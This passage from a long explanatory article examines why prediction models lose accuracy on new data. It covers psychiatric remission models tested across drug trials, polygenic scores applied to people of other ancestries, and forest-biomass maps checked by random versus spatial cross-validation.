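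The calculation is only an illustration, because neither study used ordinary linear regression. That is a bigger weakness than the Gaussian assumption. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that, whatever the distribution of the features, no method can guarantee an excess error below σ²p/(n − p + 1) for every possible set of true weights, and this bound is almost the same as the calculated value. But an elastic net shrinks the estimated weights, so it can do better than the bound when many of the true weights are near zero.

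Removing predictors also discards any information they carry. Under Sudjianto and Burakov's rule, going from 217 predictors to 33 with 1,414 patients lowers the error if the lost information accounts for less than (184/1,196)σ², or about 0.15σ², of the variance in the outcome. The rule assumes that researchers choose which predictors to keep before seeing the training data. Hieronymus and colleagues chose theirs partly because they had shown promise in preliminary analyses, which may have favoured the smaller set.

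### Results with more trials

Hieronymus and colleagues next trained an ensemble, which combined the predictions of five kinds of model using the 33 predictors. Its balanced accuracy on other patients from the 18 trials was 0.60 with 384 training patients and 0.63 with 4,384. They split the mixed data randomly, so patients from the same trials were in both the training and test sets.

Each of the 18 trials was left out in turn to test the effect of changing the trial. For 16 of them, the result fell within the 95% interval expected from random splits of the same size. About one of 18 would fall outside by chance, so there is little sign of a large loss of accuracy in new trials. But the intervals for single trials are wide, so a small average loss could go undetected. In a test set of 99 patients with 24 remissions, for example, chance can move balanced accuracy by about 0.11 either way.

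The ensemble did better, at 0.68, on 1,508 patients from three further trials that compared active drugs without a placebo group. The error on the new population was therefore lower than on the mixed data, which is a negative gap. The original researchers had run these trials differently, and only 13% of patients lacked a four-week outcome, compared with 31% in the placebo-controlled trials. The 0.68 also comes from a stricter test, because Hieronymus and colleagues kept the three additional trials out of both tuning and training, whereas they had tuned some of the models on all the placebo-controlled data, including patients later used for testing.

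They describe this accuracy as far from clinically useful. Some of the accuracy may also arise because patients whose symptoms are already close to the remission cut-off need less improvement to reach it.

Simulations by Hieronymus and colleagues suggest why better predictors are hard to find. With 400 patients and 10 informative predictors among 100, each with a correlation of 0.35 with the outcome, an elastic net reached 94% of the best achievable performance. With 1,600 patients and 50 informative predictors among 500, each with a correlation of 0.05, it reached 41% of the best achievable performance. The team infers that if routine trial data contained strong linear predictors of recovery, researchers would probably have noticed them already.

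### What predictor number leaves unexplained

Having too many predictors should lower accuracy for all new patients, including those in the same trial. When Chekroud and colleagues cross-validated within a trial, their models used the same 217 predictors but trained on at most about 433 patients. For ordinary regression with 433 patients, the formula gives an excess error of about 1.0σ², more than five times the figure for 1,414 patients. Two of the trials had fewer patients than predictors, so ordinary regression would not have had a unique solution.

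The models trained on a single trial scored 0.60 within that trial, while the models trained on four trials scored 0.54 on the trial left out. The number of predictors can explain why both scores are low, but not why the second is lower, because if it were the only problem, the single-trial models should have done worse on new patients than the pooled models. Either the optimistic choice of settings or real differences between trials could explain the gap. Nested cross-validation within each of the five trials would help to separate these explanations. Hieronymus and colleagues say that their results do not rule out an effect of differences between trials.

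The threshold for predicting remission may also matter. Hieronymus and colleagues used a probability of 0.5, and note that another threshold might have improved their results. Suppose 30% of patients remit and a model ranks patients with an AUC of 0.65, with scores that follow bell curves of equal width in those who remit and those who don't. Few patients will have a predicted probability above 0.5, so the model will identify only 10% of those who remit, and its balanced accuracy will be 0.53. With the best threshold, it would be 0.61. If Chekroud and colleagues also used 0.5, their model could have ranked patients moderately well and still scored 0.54 on a left-out trial.

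### From established illness to first episodes, and back

*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) found much better transfer between two populations that differ from each other more than most of the trials above do. One dataset had 594 people with established schizophrenia, whose average age was 41. The other had 323 people in Europe with a first episode of psychosis, whose average age was 26. After three months, 30.5% of the first group and 67.8% of the second were in remission.

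They used 91 predictors, including two cognitive tests, and chose the model settings by nested cross-validation. The table gives the balanced accuracy for remission. When the training and test populations are the same, the accuracy comes from cross-validation.

| Tested on | Trained on established illness | Trained on first episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Established illness | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| First episodes | 63.5% | 62.4% |

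The model trained on patients with established illness scored 5.5 points lower when tested on first-episode patients, while the model trained on first-episode patients scored 3.3 points higher when tested on established illness. As with the X-ray networks, comparing both models on the same patients is more informative. On patients with established illness, the first-episode model scored 3.3 points lower than the model trained on that group. On first-episode patients, the established-illness model scored 1.1 points higher than the first-episode model, perhaps because it had more training patients. Training on a different population therefore made little difference, and most of the 5.5-point fall probably reflects how hard first-episode outcomes are to predict.

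The result depended heavily on the definition of the outcome. Models for the total symptom score after three months also transferred, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.58 in the other population. But the percentage change in symptoms was hard to predict anywhere, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.23, and the models for a 25% reduction did not transfer at all. A patient with severe symptoms at the start is likely to have a high score three months later, so a model can predict the final score partly from the first one. The first score helps much less in predicting the change.

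Baseline severity may also explain much of the model's success in predicting remission. When Coutts and colleagues divided the patients with established illness into four groups by initial severity, the model's balanced accuracy was between 50% and 62% within each group, compared with 69% overall. They point out that it did best in the two middle groups, and argue that it must also have used information other than severity.

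Although its balanced accuracy transferred well, the model trained on patients with established illness overestimated the risk of non-remission in first-episode patients, who recover more often. Coutts and colleagues suggest recalibrating such models locally before use.

### Other psychiatric models tested on outside data

*Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 studies of models for mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders. The pooled score was 0.72, mostly from AUCs or equivalent measures, so it is not directly comparable with the balanced accuracies above. If the model's scores in each outcome group are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.66 at the best threshold.

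Scores varied widely around the average. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the score of another such model would fall, ran from 0.46 to 0.89. When a study reported several models for an outcome, Burghoorn and colleagues selected the best one, which would tend to raise the average. They judged only two of the 28 studies to be of low concern for both bias and practical applicability.

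The number of predictors did not explain the differences between models. This is weak evidence against Hieronymus and colleagues' argument, because the harm from extra predictors depends on how many there are relative to the number of patients, and on how many are informative. A model with 30 predictors and 60 patients has far more excess error than one with 100 predictors and 50,000 patients.

Performance also drops by widely varying amounts when models that predict how well people with psychosis will later function in work and social life are tested on outside data. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* reviewed four studies with external validation, and all four reported a drop. The smallest was 2.3%, and the largest was from 78.9% to 59.3%.

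Even a model that predicts remission well in every trial may not help doctors choose a treatment. Among patients with outcome data in the 18 schizophrenia trials, 36.4% of those on a drug and 31.1% of those on a placebo were in remission at four weeks. Many of the patients a model correctly predicts will be in remission would therefore have been in remission without the drug. *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression* reports a test for this problem. A model trained on brain scans of patients who received ketamine had a balanced accuracy of 60.0% in ketamine patients from other sites, but only 41.1%, no better than chance, in a separate group who received saline.

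## Genetic risk scores: predictions tested in people of other ancestry

Genetic predictors are often trained on hundreds of thousands of people, far more than the schizophrenia models were. They still lose much of their accuracy in people whose ancestors came from a different part of the world than the training group's ancestors did.

A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a trait, such as height or diabetes. It adds up the effects of many genetic variants, which are places in the genome where people differ, usually by one DNA letter:

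score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and the weight w is the variant's estimated effect per copy. If a height score uses two variants with weights of 0.3 cm and −0.1 cm, a person with two copies of the first and one of the second has a score of 0.5 cm. Researchers estimate the weights in a genome-wide association study, which tests variants across the genome for a link with the trait.

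Each person supplies one record, so once researchers exclude relatives, a random split keeps the people in the test set separate from those in the training data. Accuracy on the held-out people is then a fair estimate for other people from the same population, but not for people from other populations. The population studied is usually European. In *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities*, Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019) estimated that people of European descent made up about 79% of participants in genetic studies but 16% of the world's population. The imbalance persists, and *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) cites an estimate that under 14% of participants have non-European ancestry.

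Martin and colleagues measured the new-population error for 17 traits, including height, body mass index (BMI) and blood measurements. They took weights from European-ancestry studies and tested the scores on other people in UK Biobank, a collection of health and genetic data from about 500,000 British volunteers. Compared with people of European ancestry, the average R² was about 37% lower in people of Hispanic or Latino ancestry and in people of South Asian ancestry. It was 50% lower in people of East Asian ancestry and 78% lower in people of African ancestry. (The authors' manuscript gives somewhat larger losses for three of the four groups than the published version.)

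To check whether Europeans are simply easier to predict, Martin and colleagues ran association studies of equal size in Britain and Japan. Scores did better in the country where they were trained. Neither country's scores worked well in British people of African descent, whose ancestry was a poor match for both training groups.

### How the same weight comes to predict less

An association study seldom identifies the variant that affects the trait. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together, a correlation known as linkage disequilibrium. A measured variant, or marker, can therefore serve as a proxy for a nearby causal variant, but its accuracy as a proxy depends on the population's history.

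Suppose a causal variant adds 1 cm to height per copy in two populations. In both, half of all chromosomes carry the causal variant and half carry the marker. The populations differ only in how often the same chromosome carries both.

| | Training population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosomes with the marker that also have the causal variant | 90% | 70% |
| Chromosomes without the marker that have the causal variant | 10% | 30% |
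| Average height difference per copy of the marker | 0.8 cm | 0.4 cm |
| Correlation between marker and causal variant (r) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of the causal variant's contribution that the marker captures (r²) | 64% | 16% |

An association study in the training population gives the marker a weight of 0.8. In the second population, the biology is identical, but the marker captures only a quarter as much of the variation in height, and the weight is twice the true slope of 0.4. Compared with ignoring the marker, using a weight w where the true slope is b changes the mean squared error by (w² − 2wb) times the variance of the marker. With w = 0.8 and b = 0.4, that change is zero, so including the marker does not improve the prediction.

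The correlations change by different amounts from marker to marker, so multiplying all the weights by the same number does not repair the predictions. If every correlation halved, halving all the weights would repair them as far as possible.

Three other differences between populations can lower accuracy, even for a score that uses the causal variants themselves:

- **Frequency.** A variant with frequency p and effect β contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance of the trait. For β = 1, that is 0.5 at a frequency of 50% and 0.18 at 10%. The weight is still right, but the variant distinguishes fewer people. Association studies also find variants more easily where they are common, so they miss some that matter mainly elsewhere.
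- **Causal effects.** A copy of the variant might add 1 cm in one population and 0.5 cm in another, for instance because its effect depends on diet.
- **Environment.** If a score explains 0.2 units of variance and everything else contributes 0.8, its R² is 20%. If everything else contributes 1.6, its R² is 11%, although it predicts the genetic part just as well.

### Which cause the evidence supports

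Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, derived a formula that separates these causes:

relative accuracy ≈ ρ² × (h₂² / h₁²) × (a term for marker correlations and frequencies)

Relative accuracy is the score's R² in the new population divided by its R² in the training population. The symbol ρ is the correlation between causal effects in the two populations, and h² is heritability, the share of a trait's variance that comes from genes. Environmental differences affect relative accuracy through h².

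The simulated traits had identical causal effects and heritability in every population, so only differences in marker correlations and frequencies could reduce accuracy. Accuracy still fell to about 91% of its level in Europeans for people of South Asian ancestry, 77% for people of East Asian ancestry and 46% for people of African ancestry. A version of the formula that treats the markers as the causal variants, leaving frequency as the only difference, predicted about twice the accuracy that the simulations produced for African ancestry. Changes in correlation therefore reduced accuracy much more than changes in the markers' frequencies.

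In UK Biobank data, differences between ancestries in variant frequencies and in the correlations between variants together explained 70% to 80% of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry for traits such as BMI and type 2 diabetes. These scores used only variants that passed a strict significance test, so the share could differ for scores that also include many variants with weaker associations.

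Causal effects seem to be similar across ancestries on average, at least for some traits. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.94 between effects on height in European and African ancestry backgrounds. Since the formula squares this correlation (ρ), the difference in effects would reduce accuracy by only 12%. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* (Hu, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes effects as widely conserved between human groups.

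Other comparisons found larger differences. Martin and colleagues estimated that genetic effects in British and Japanese people had correlations of 0.69 for height and 0.75 for BMI. If accurate, the 0.69 correlation would halve the accuracy for height even if marker correlations were the same in both populations. But some of the difference may arise because the British data came from healthier-than-average volunteers and the Japanese data from hospital patients. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023) compared East Asians and Europeans on 31 diseases and traits. Effects differed more than usual at positions in the genome that have changed little during mammalian evolution, which the study linked to stronger interactions between genes and environment. Shi, Gazal and colleagues (2021) also reported population-specific effects in *Population-specific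 causal disease effect sizes in functionally important regions impacted by selection*.

The best-supported main cause of the higher prediction error is that genetic markers track causal variants differently across ancestries, particularly for African ancestry. The evidence on environment is weaker because most studies compare ancestry groups that also live in different circumstances.

### Accuracy as a function of genetic distance

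A test on "Europeans" or "East Asians" gives one number for everyone with that label. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, instead calculated each person's distance from the training sample:

1. Apply principal component analysis to the training sample's genetic data. This finds the directions along which people in the sample differ most, and the first 20 are kept as axes.
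2. Find the person's coordinates c₁ to c₂₀ on these axes, with the centre of the training sample at zero.
3. Calculate the straight-line distance, d = √(c₁² + c₂² + … + c₂₀²).

They also estimated how accurate the score should be for each person:

individual accuracy = 1 − (variance of the person's genetic value given the training data) / (variance before training)

A person's genetic value is the score that person would have if the true effects were known. It is harder to estimate for people who are further from the training sample. In ordinary regression, for example, errors in the weights add σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x to the expected squared error for a person with features x. The formula for excess error in the drug trials averages this quantity over people like those in the training data. The quantity can be much larger than that average for a person whose x lies in a direction in which the training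 sample hardly varied.

Ding and colleagues trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 people whom UK Biobank classes as white British and applied them to 36,778 people in a Los Angeles biobank. The correlation between a person's genetic distance from the training group and the score's accuracy for that person averaged −0.95 across the traits. Among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth.

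Accuracy also overlapped between labels. For height, the closest tenth of Hispanic and Latino people had an average accuracy of 0.71, the same as the most distant tenth of Europeans. A test by label would have given these two sets of people different figures, and no figure to the 6% of people who did not fit any label, whose estimated accuracies ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. The result for a label also depends on who is in the sample, because including more distant people lowers the average.

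The correlation of −0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks because the individual accuracies come from a model in which every variant has the same effect in everyone. In that model, accuracy depends almost directly on distance. Ding and colleagues describe these accuracies as upper bounds. For a more independent check, they divided the Los Angeles participants into 20 bands by distance and calculated how well the score predicted measured height in each band. Accuracy again fell with distance, with a correlation of −0.92.

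The model can miss the effect of a variant such as Duffy-null, which is strongly associated with counts of neutrophils (white blood cells) in people of African ancestry, who tend to have lower counts. The variant is so rare among white British people that the training data excluded it. In Los Angeles, neutrophil counts fell slightly with distance while the scores rose, and the model overestimated the score's accuracy for African Americans.

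### Differences within one ancestry group

The accuracy of genetic risk scores can vary even among people of similar ancestry. In *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020) studied 337,536 unrelated white British people in UK Biobank. They trained scores on a mixed sample and tested them on other participants, grouped by sex, age or neighbourhood deprivation. They measured accuracy as the increase in R² from adding the score to a model that already included variables such as age and sex.

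| Trait | Groups compared | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Diastolic blood pressure | Women / men | 1.15 |
| BMI | Youngest quarter / oldest quarter | 1.4 |
| Years of schooling | Most deprived quarter / least deprived quarter | 2 |

The twofold difference in accuracy for schooling is as large as the average drop from Europeans to East Asians. Testing on a random holdout from the white British sample would have given a single accuracy for each trait, too high for some of these groups and too low for others.

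More varied environments in some groups cannot alone explain the results. If genetic variance were the same in every group and only the environments differed, heritability would be lowest where the trait varied most. Mostafavi and colleagues found that heritability stayed the same or rose as the trait's variance increased. The same variants also seemed to matter across groups, because the correlations between their genetic effects were close to 1.

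However, the correlation can be 1 even if every effect is 20% larger in one group, which would make that group's genetic variance 1.2² = 1.44 times as large. Mostafavi and colleagues found larger effects in the groups with higher accuracy. The schooling result needs more caution because education influences where people live as adults, so selecting people by deprivation also restricts the range of schooling in each group.

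Accuracy also depended on whether the training study estimated the weights from unrelated people or by comparing siblings, even when the estimates were equally precise. One possible reason is that parents' genes also shape the home in which a child grows up. Siblings share that home, so comparing them removes much of its effect, while weights from unrelated people include part of it along with the effect of the child's own genes.

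### The dispute over genetic distance

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, present the main challenge to genetic distance as an explanation. They trained scores for 15 traits on 336,923 white British people and tested them on 69,500 other UK Biobank participants. For height, accuracy in groups of 278 people fell steadily with distance, but distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individuals' squared prediction errors. Neighbourhood deprivation explained between 0.02% and 0.53% of this variation, depending on the trait, and more than distance did for most traits.

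The 0.51% does not by itself show that distance is unimportant. Suppose distance alone determines accuracy, and a score explains 20% of a trait's variance in the half of people closest to the training sample and 5% in the other half. If the trait's total variance is 1, the average squared error is 0.80 in the close half and 0.95 in the distant half. Individual squared errors vary much more within each half than these averages differ. If errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of their squares is √2 times the average square, or 1.13 in the close half and 1.34 in the distant half. Distance then explains only about 0.4% of the variation in individual squared errors, even though the score explains four times as much of the trait's variance in the close half.

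The comparison with deprivation is more informative because the same noise affects both. Squared errors grew steadily with deprivation for 11 of the 15 traits. Some of that rise could come from traits varying more among deprived people, which would increase the errors even if the score captured just as much genetic variation.

The results for some traits are harder to explain by distance. Accuracy for weight and body fat peaked at intermediate distances. For white blood cell counts, it dropped almost to zero a short distance from the training sample. Wang, Lin and colleagues re-estimated the variants' effects in the test participants closest to the training sample. For lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, 31.7% of the effects changed sign, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a blood fat with similar heritability. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that natural selection on the immune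 system has made the lymphocyte effects change quickly between populations. If so, differences in causal effects matter much more for immune traits than for height.

The results also depended on the measure of accuracy. Among people genetically far from the training sample, the R² for white blood cell count was near zero, yet individual squared errors were smaller than among people close to it. This can happen if the trait varies less in the distant groups, because R² measures error relative to the trait's variance.

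For type 2 diabetes, the proportion of cases that the score detected rose with distance, while the proportion of its positive predictions that were correct stayed roughly constant. A shift in the average score could contribute to this. Wang, Lin and colleagues counted anyone above the 75th percentile of the training sample as a predicted case, so if scores are higher in a distant group, more of its members exceed that threshold. Ding and colleagues found that the score rose or fell with distance for 82 of 84 traits, and for 30 of these, the trait changed in the opposite direction to the score. A cut-off may therefore need resetting for each population, as with the X-ray alerts.

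Average accuracy still tends to fall with distance, but these results mean that distance is a poor guide to how large the error will be for a particular person and cannot replace a test for each trait.

### Training on several ancestries

Developers have tried to reduce the loss by adding people of other ancestries to the training data. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (Oselu, Isewon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three broad approaches. The simplest pools all the association studies to estimate one set of weights. Joint models, such as PRS-CSx, estimate separate weights for each population but use evidence from all of them about which variants matter. Stacking trains a score for each ancestry and then combines the scores, using a separate sample from the target population to set how much each one counts.

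Matching the ancestry is not always enough, because the matched training sample may be small. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* (2026) describes scores for a common heart-rhythm disorder, trained on studies with about 270,000 cases in total. The 2025 preprint compared ancestry-specific scores with an established score trained on all ancestries together. It used the odds ratio per standard deviation, which is the factor by which the odds of disease multiply when the score rises by one standard deviation. A higher ratio means better prediction. The ancestry-specific score's ratio was 0.13 higher in Europeans, but 0.04 lower in people of African ancestry and 0.26 lower in people of American ancestry, a category that mainly covers people with Latin American roots. Combining each ancestry-specific score with an all-ancestry score gave better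 results than the established score.

A clear improvement can still leave most of the gap open. Suppose a European score explains 20% of a trait's variance in Europeans and 4% in people of African ancestry. A second score, from a small African-ancestry study, explains 3% in the latter group. If the two scores have correlations a and b with the trait and c with each other, the best combination explains

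R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

With a² = 0.04, b² = 0.03 and c = 0.3, the combination explains 5.4%. That is a third more than the European score explains alone, but it closes only 1.4 points of a 16-point gap.

How much accuracy a score loses in people of other ancestry varies by trait. In *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* (2026), scores trained on white British people lost much more accuracy for height than for cholesterol. For HDL cholesterol in South Asians, the loss was close to zero, which left little room for improvement from training on more ancestries. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) found much larger losses. European-trained scores for smoking and other substance use kept on average 36% of their accuracy in people of American ancestry and 3.8% in people of African ancestry. The figure for East Asian ancestry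 was 22.5%, but it covers only two of the five traits because the samples for the others were too small.

Diverse training data help most when they contain important variants that European data lack. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* (2023) compared European-only training data with more diverse data and found the largest gains for haemoglobin concentration and white blood cell count. Both traits depend partly on large-effect variants that are more common in African populations.

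Oselu and colleagues warn that comparisons of methods often mix the benefit of a new method with the benefit of more data. A fair test would use the same association studies and the same tuning sample for every method. Even then, the best method and source population depend on the setting, and using data from another population does not always help.

Developers also need to define the target population more narrowly than by continent. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability* found that accuracy differs as much between African ancestries from different regions as between the ancestries of other continents. A score that performs well in African Americans may therefore perform poorly in Uganda or South Africa, so developers who plan to use it there need to test it on people from those countries.

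## Forest maps: test plots near to and far from training plots

Environmental maps become less accurate the farther a place is from the nearest measurement, just as genetic scores become less accurate with genetic distance from the training sample. If few places on a map are far from any measurement, a grouped split that tests only on distant places can make the map look less accurate than it is.

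Researchers use maps of forest biomass, the mass of living trees above the ground, to estimate how much carbon forests store. Field crews can measure trees only in small plots, so researchers train a model on those plots to predict biomass from satellite images, climate records and terrain. They then apply the model to every square kilometre.

Nearby places tend to have similar forests, climates and soils. Geographers call this resemblance spatial autocorrelation, and measure it with a variogram:

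γ(h) = ½ E[(z(s) − z(s + h))²]

Here z(s) is the biomass at place s, and z(s + h) is the biomass at a place h kilometres away. The curve usually rises with distance and levels off at a distance called the range. Beyond the range, two places are no more alike than two picked at random.

Autocorrelation alone can produce a fairly high R². If the biomass at two places a given distance apart has a correlation of ρ, a linear prediction of one from the other has an R² of ρ². Predicting a plot's biomass from a neighbouring plot with a correlation of 0.7 therefore gives an R² of 0.49 without any information about climate or vegetation. Plots farther apart than the autocorrelation range are uncorrelated, so the same method gives an R² of zero.

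### Biomass in central Africa

Two widely used maps of tropical biomass show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although their makers reported high accuracy for both. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) suspected that random test sets had hidden how poorly the models behind the maps predicted biomass. They could not check those maps directly because the locations of the reference data were not public, so they built a similar model from their own data.

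Their data came from logging companies' inventories in five central African countries, which covered 11.8 million trees in 191,563 plots. They averaged the plots within each square kilometre and dropped squares with fewer than three plots or with sparse or disturbed forest, which left 28,225 squares. They trained a random forest on 36 features: nine from satellite images and 27 describing climate, terrain and soil.

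The model was tested first with a random split into ten parts, and then with a grouped split into 44 regions, each at most 150 km across.

| Method | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, random split | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Random forest, split by region | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always guessing the training average | – | 82 |

R² here is the squared correlation between predictions and measurements, so it cannot be negative. Under the definition used for the exam data, the split by region gives 1 − 77.5²/82², or 0.11, so the model was only slightly better than a constant guess.

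In a third test, Ploton and colleagues controlled the distance between test and training data. For each of 1,000 test squares, they deleted all training squares within a given radius, retrained the model and predicted the test square's biomass. They repeated this for radii from 0 to 150 km. R² was 0.50 with no deletion, about 0.15 at 50 km and close to zero beyond 100 km, which roughly matches the range of biomass in the variogram, about 120 km. The split by region gave an R² above zero, probably because squares near the edge of one region still had training squares just across the boundary.

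Deleting a test square's neighbours from the training data can also remove every example of its climate or terrain. Ploton and colleagues therefore excluded test squares whose features fell outside the range of the training data left after deletion at the largest radius, so the model did not fail simply because test conditions were more extreme than those in training. Some of the remaining test squares could still have combined values in ways not seen in training.

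A random forest given only latitude and longitude did about as well as the full model at every radius. The team also predicted each square's coordinates from the 36 features, with a typical error of about 25 km. The features therefore indicate roughly where a square is, much as voice features indicate who is speaking, so the model can use the biomass of nearby training squares to make its predictions.

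Using nearby measurements is a legitimate way to fill a gap in a map, unlike copying a patient's known diagnosis. The random-split score may therefore be a fair estimate of the error for unmeasured forest close to the plots. But it is not evidence that biomass can be predicted from satellite images, or that the model would work far from any plot. Ploton and colleagues argued that the earlier tropical maps would be no better than simple interpolation between the reference measurements, not that the maps were wrong.

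### Testing at randomly chosen places

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied that autocorrelation does not invalidate a test if researchers choose the test places at random from the whole map.

Once a map is finished, the error in each cell is fixed. If every cell is equally likely to be chosen for testing, the mean squared error of the chosen cells is an unbiased estimate of the whole map's, even if neighbouring cells have similar errors and some test cells lie next to training plots. If a tenth of the map lies next to a training plot, about a tenth of the test cells will too. Those cells belong in the test because people will also use that part of the map.

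Such a test set is a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the chances differ, researchers can correct by weighting each test cell by the inverse of its chance. Excluding cells near the training plots removes cells that are easier to predict, so the estimated error is too high. This argument resembles Little's objection to splitting by person, but it depends on how researchers choose the test places.

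A random split of existing plots draws from the places that crews happened to visit, so it does not usually give a probability sample of the map. Wadoux and colleagues acknowledged this, and expected the random split to work well when the plots cover the map evenly but to understate the error when they are clustered.

They tested this on an area of 928 by 1,642 km in the Amazon basin, treating an existing biomass map as the truth so that they could calculate the error in every cell. They drew 500 training cells either on a regular grid, at random or in clusters. They trained a random forest on 28 features, estimated its error in several ways, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

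A separate random sample of 500 test cells gave unbiased estimates for all three layouts. The random split was nearly unbiased for the grid and the random places, but too optimistic for the clusters. Splitting by region and deleting all training cells within 350 km of the test cell were both too pessimistic for every layout. Even for the clusters, the random split was closer to the truth than either of these methods.

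The 350 km radius follows the method of Ploton and colleagues and is slightly larger than the autocorrelation range of biomass in this area. With 500 randomly placed training cells in an area of this size, the average cell is about 28 km from the nearest training cell. A circle with a radius of 350 km covers about a quarter of the area. The test therefore measured the error for a much harder task than the map required, using a model trained on up to a quarter less data.

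The existing map that served as the truth was a model's output, based partly on satellite images, so the simulation provides little evidence about how well satellites detect real biomass. Researchers can still use it to compare ways of estimating a map's error, because the true error is known in every cell.

### When each side is correct

Suppose a model's average error is 50 tonnes per hectare within 20 km of a training plot and 80 tonnes elsewhere. The map's average error then depends only on how much of the map is within 20 km of a training plot. The table compares three layouts, assuming that spatial blocks put every test plot more than 20 km from the training plots.

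| Layout of plots | Map within 20 km of a plot | Plots within 20 km of another plot | True error of map | Random split | Spatial blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 100% | 100% | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Partly clustered | 60% | 90% | 62 | 53 | 80 |
| Strongly clustered | 10% | 100% | 77 | 50 | 80 |

When plots are evenly spread, the random split gives the correct error and the block split overstates it by 60%. When plots are strongly clustered, the block split is nearly correct and the random split understates the error by about a third. Both splits are wrong when the clustering is moderate. A probability sample of test locations would give the true error in all three cases, apart from sampling noise.

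The central African plots are clustered in 113 logging concessions, with large unsampled areas between them. The random-split R² of 0.53 is therefore probably too high for a map of the whole region, by Wadoux and colleagues' own reasoning. The R² of 0.14 could be too low if much of the unmeasured forest lies close to a plot.

Several members of the same team then looked for a better estimate. *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (De Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022) used a random split but gave more weight to errors at isolated plots. In the partly clustered example, 10% of the plots are isolated, but they represent 40% of the map. Giving their errors a weight of 4, and errors at the other plots a weight of 0.67, raises the estimate from 53 to the correct 62.

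They tested the weighted estimate on maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, using five plot layouts, one of them copied from the central African plots. In four of the layouts, the weighted estimate was less biased than both the ordinary random split and the spatial blocks. The exception was the most strongly clustered layout, where the model had to extrapolate to large parts of the map. Weighting cannot help when there are hardly any isolated plots to weight. The spatial blocks came closest to the true error in that layout, but they were still biased.

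### Matching the distances

Another solution is to make the test as hard as the map. Milà (2026), in *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST*, describes a method that does this by adjusting the distances between test and training points:

1. Spread points over the area to be mapped and measure the distance from each to its nearest training plot. For every distance r, record the share of points with a plot within r.
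2. Hold out each plot in turn and record the same shares for the distance to its nearest remaining plot.
3. Wherever the second share is higher than the first, the test is too easy at that distance. Remove training plots close to some of the test plots until the shares match.
4. Predict each held-out plot with a model trained on its remaining plots, and calculate the error over all the predictions together.

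If the plots are evenly spread, step 3 removes almost nothing and the method becomes ordinary cross-validation with one plot held out at a time. In Milà's example of 195 temperature stations spread across Spain, R² was 0.91 with and without matching. For 124 Spanish air-pollution stations concentrated in certain areas, matching lowered R² from 0.35 to 0.19, although it removed only about four neighbouring stations per test on average.

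The method trains one model per plot, which is slow for large datasets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, developed a version with k parts, or folds. It first tests whether the plots are clustered relative to the map, and uses a random split if they are not. If they are, the procedure continues as follows:

1. Group the plots by location into q clusters, and combine the clusters into k folds. Repeat this for up to 100 values of q, from a few large clusters to one cluster per plot.
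2. For each division, calculate G_test(r), the share of test plots with a training plot within distance r.
3. Compare it with G_map(r), the same share for points on the map, by measuring the area between the two curves: W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_map(r)| dr.
4. Use the division with the smallest W.

W is the average amount by which the test distances would have to change to match those on the map. If every test plot is 5 km from a training plot, while half the map is 5 km away and half is 45 km away, W is 0.5 × 40, or 20 km.

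With 4,000 strongly clustered plots, the new version cut the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. It gave fairly reliable error estimates for all five layouts in a simulation of the Iberian Peninsula, and divisions with a smaller W generally gave better estimates. In a second simulation covering Europe, it underestimated the error for strongly clustered plots. W explained only 28% of the variation in how far the estimates were off, so distance in kilometres does not fully measure how hard a place is to predict.

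Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) point out in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* that changing the split usually doesn't change the map, because the final model uses all the plots. The map changes only if researchers also use the split to choose features or settings.

### The area of applicability

An average error says nothing about which parts of the map to trust. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking the area of applicability, the places similar enough to the training data for the cross-validated error to hold on average. They calculate a dissimilarity index for each place:

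1. Put all features on the same scale by subtracting their training averages and dividing by their standard deviations.
2. Multiply each feature by its importance in the model, so that irrelevant features count for little.
3. Find the distance, in these weighted features, from the new place to the nearest training point.
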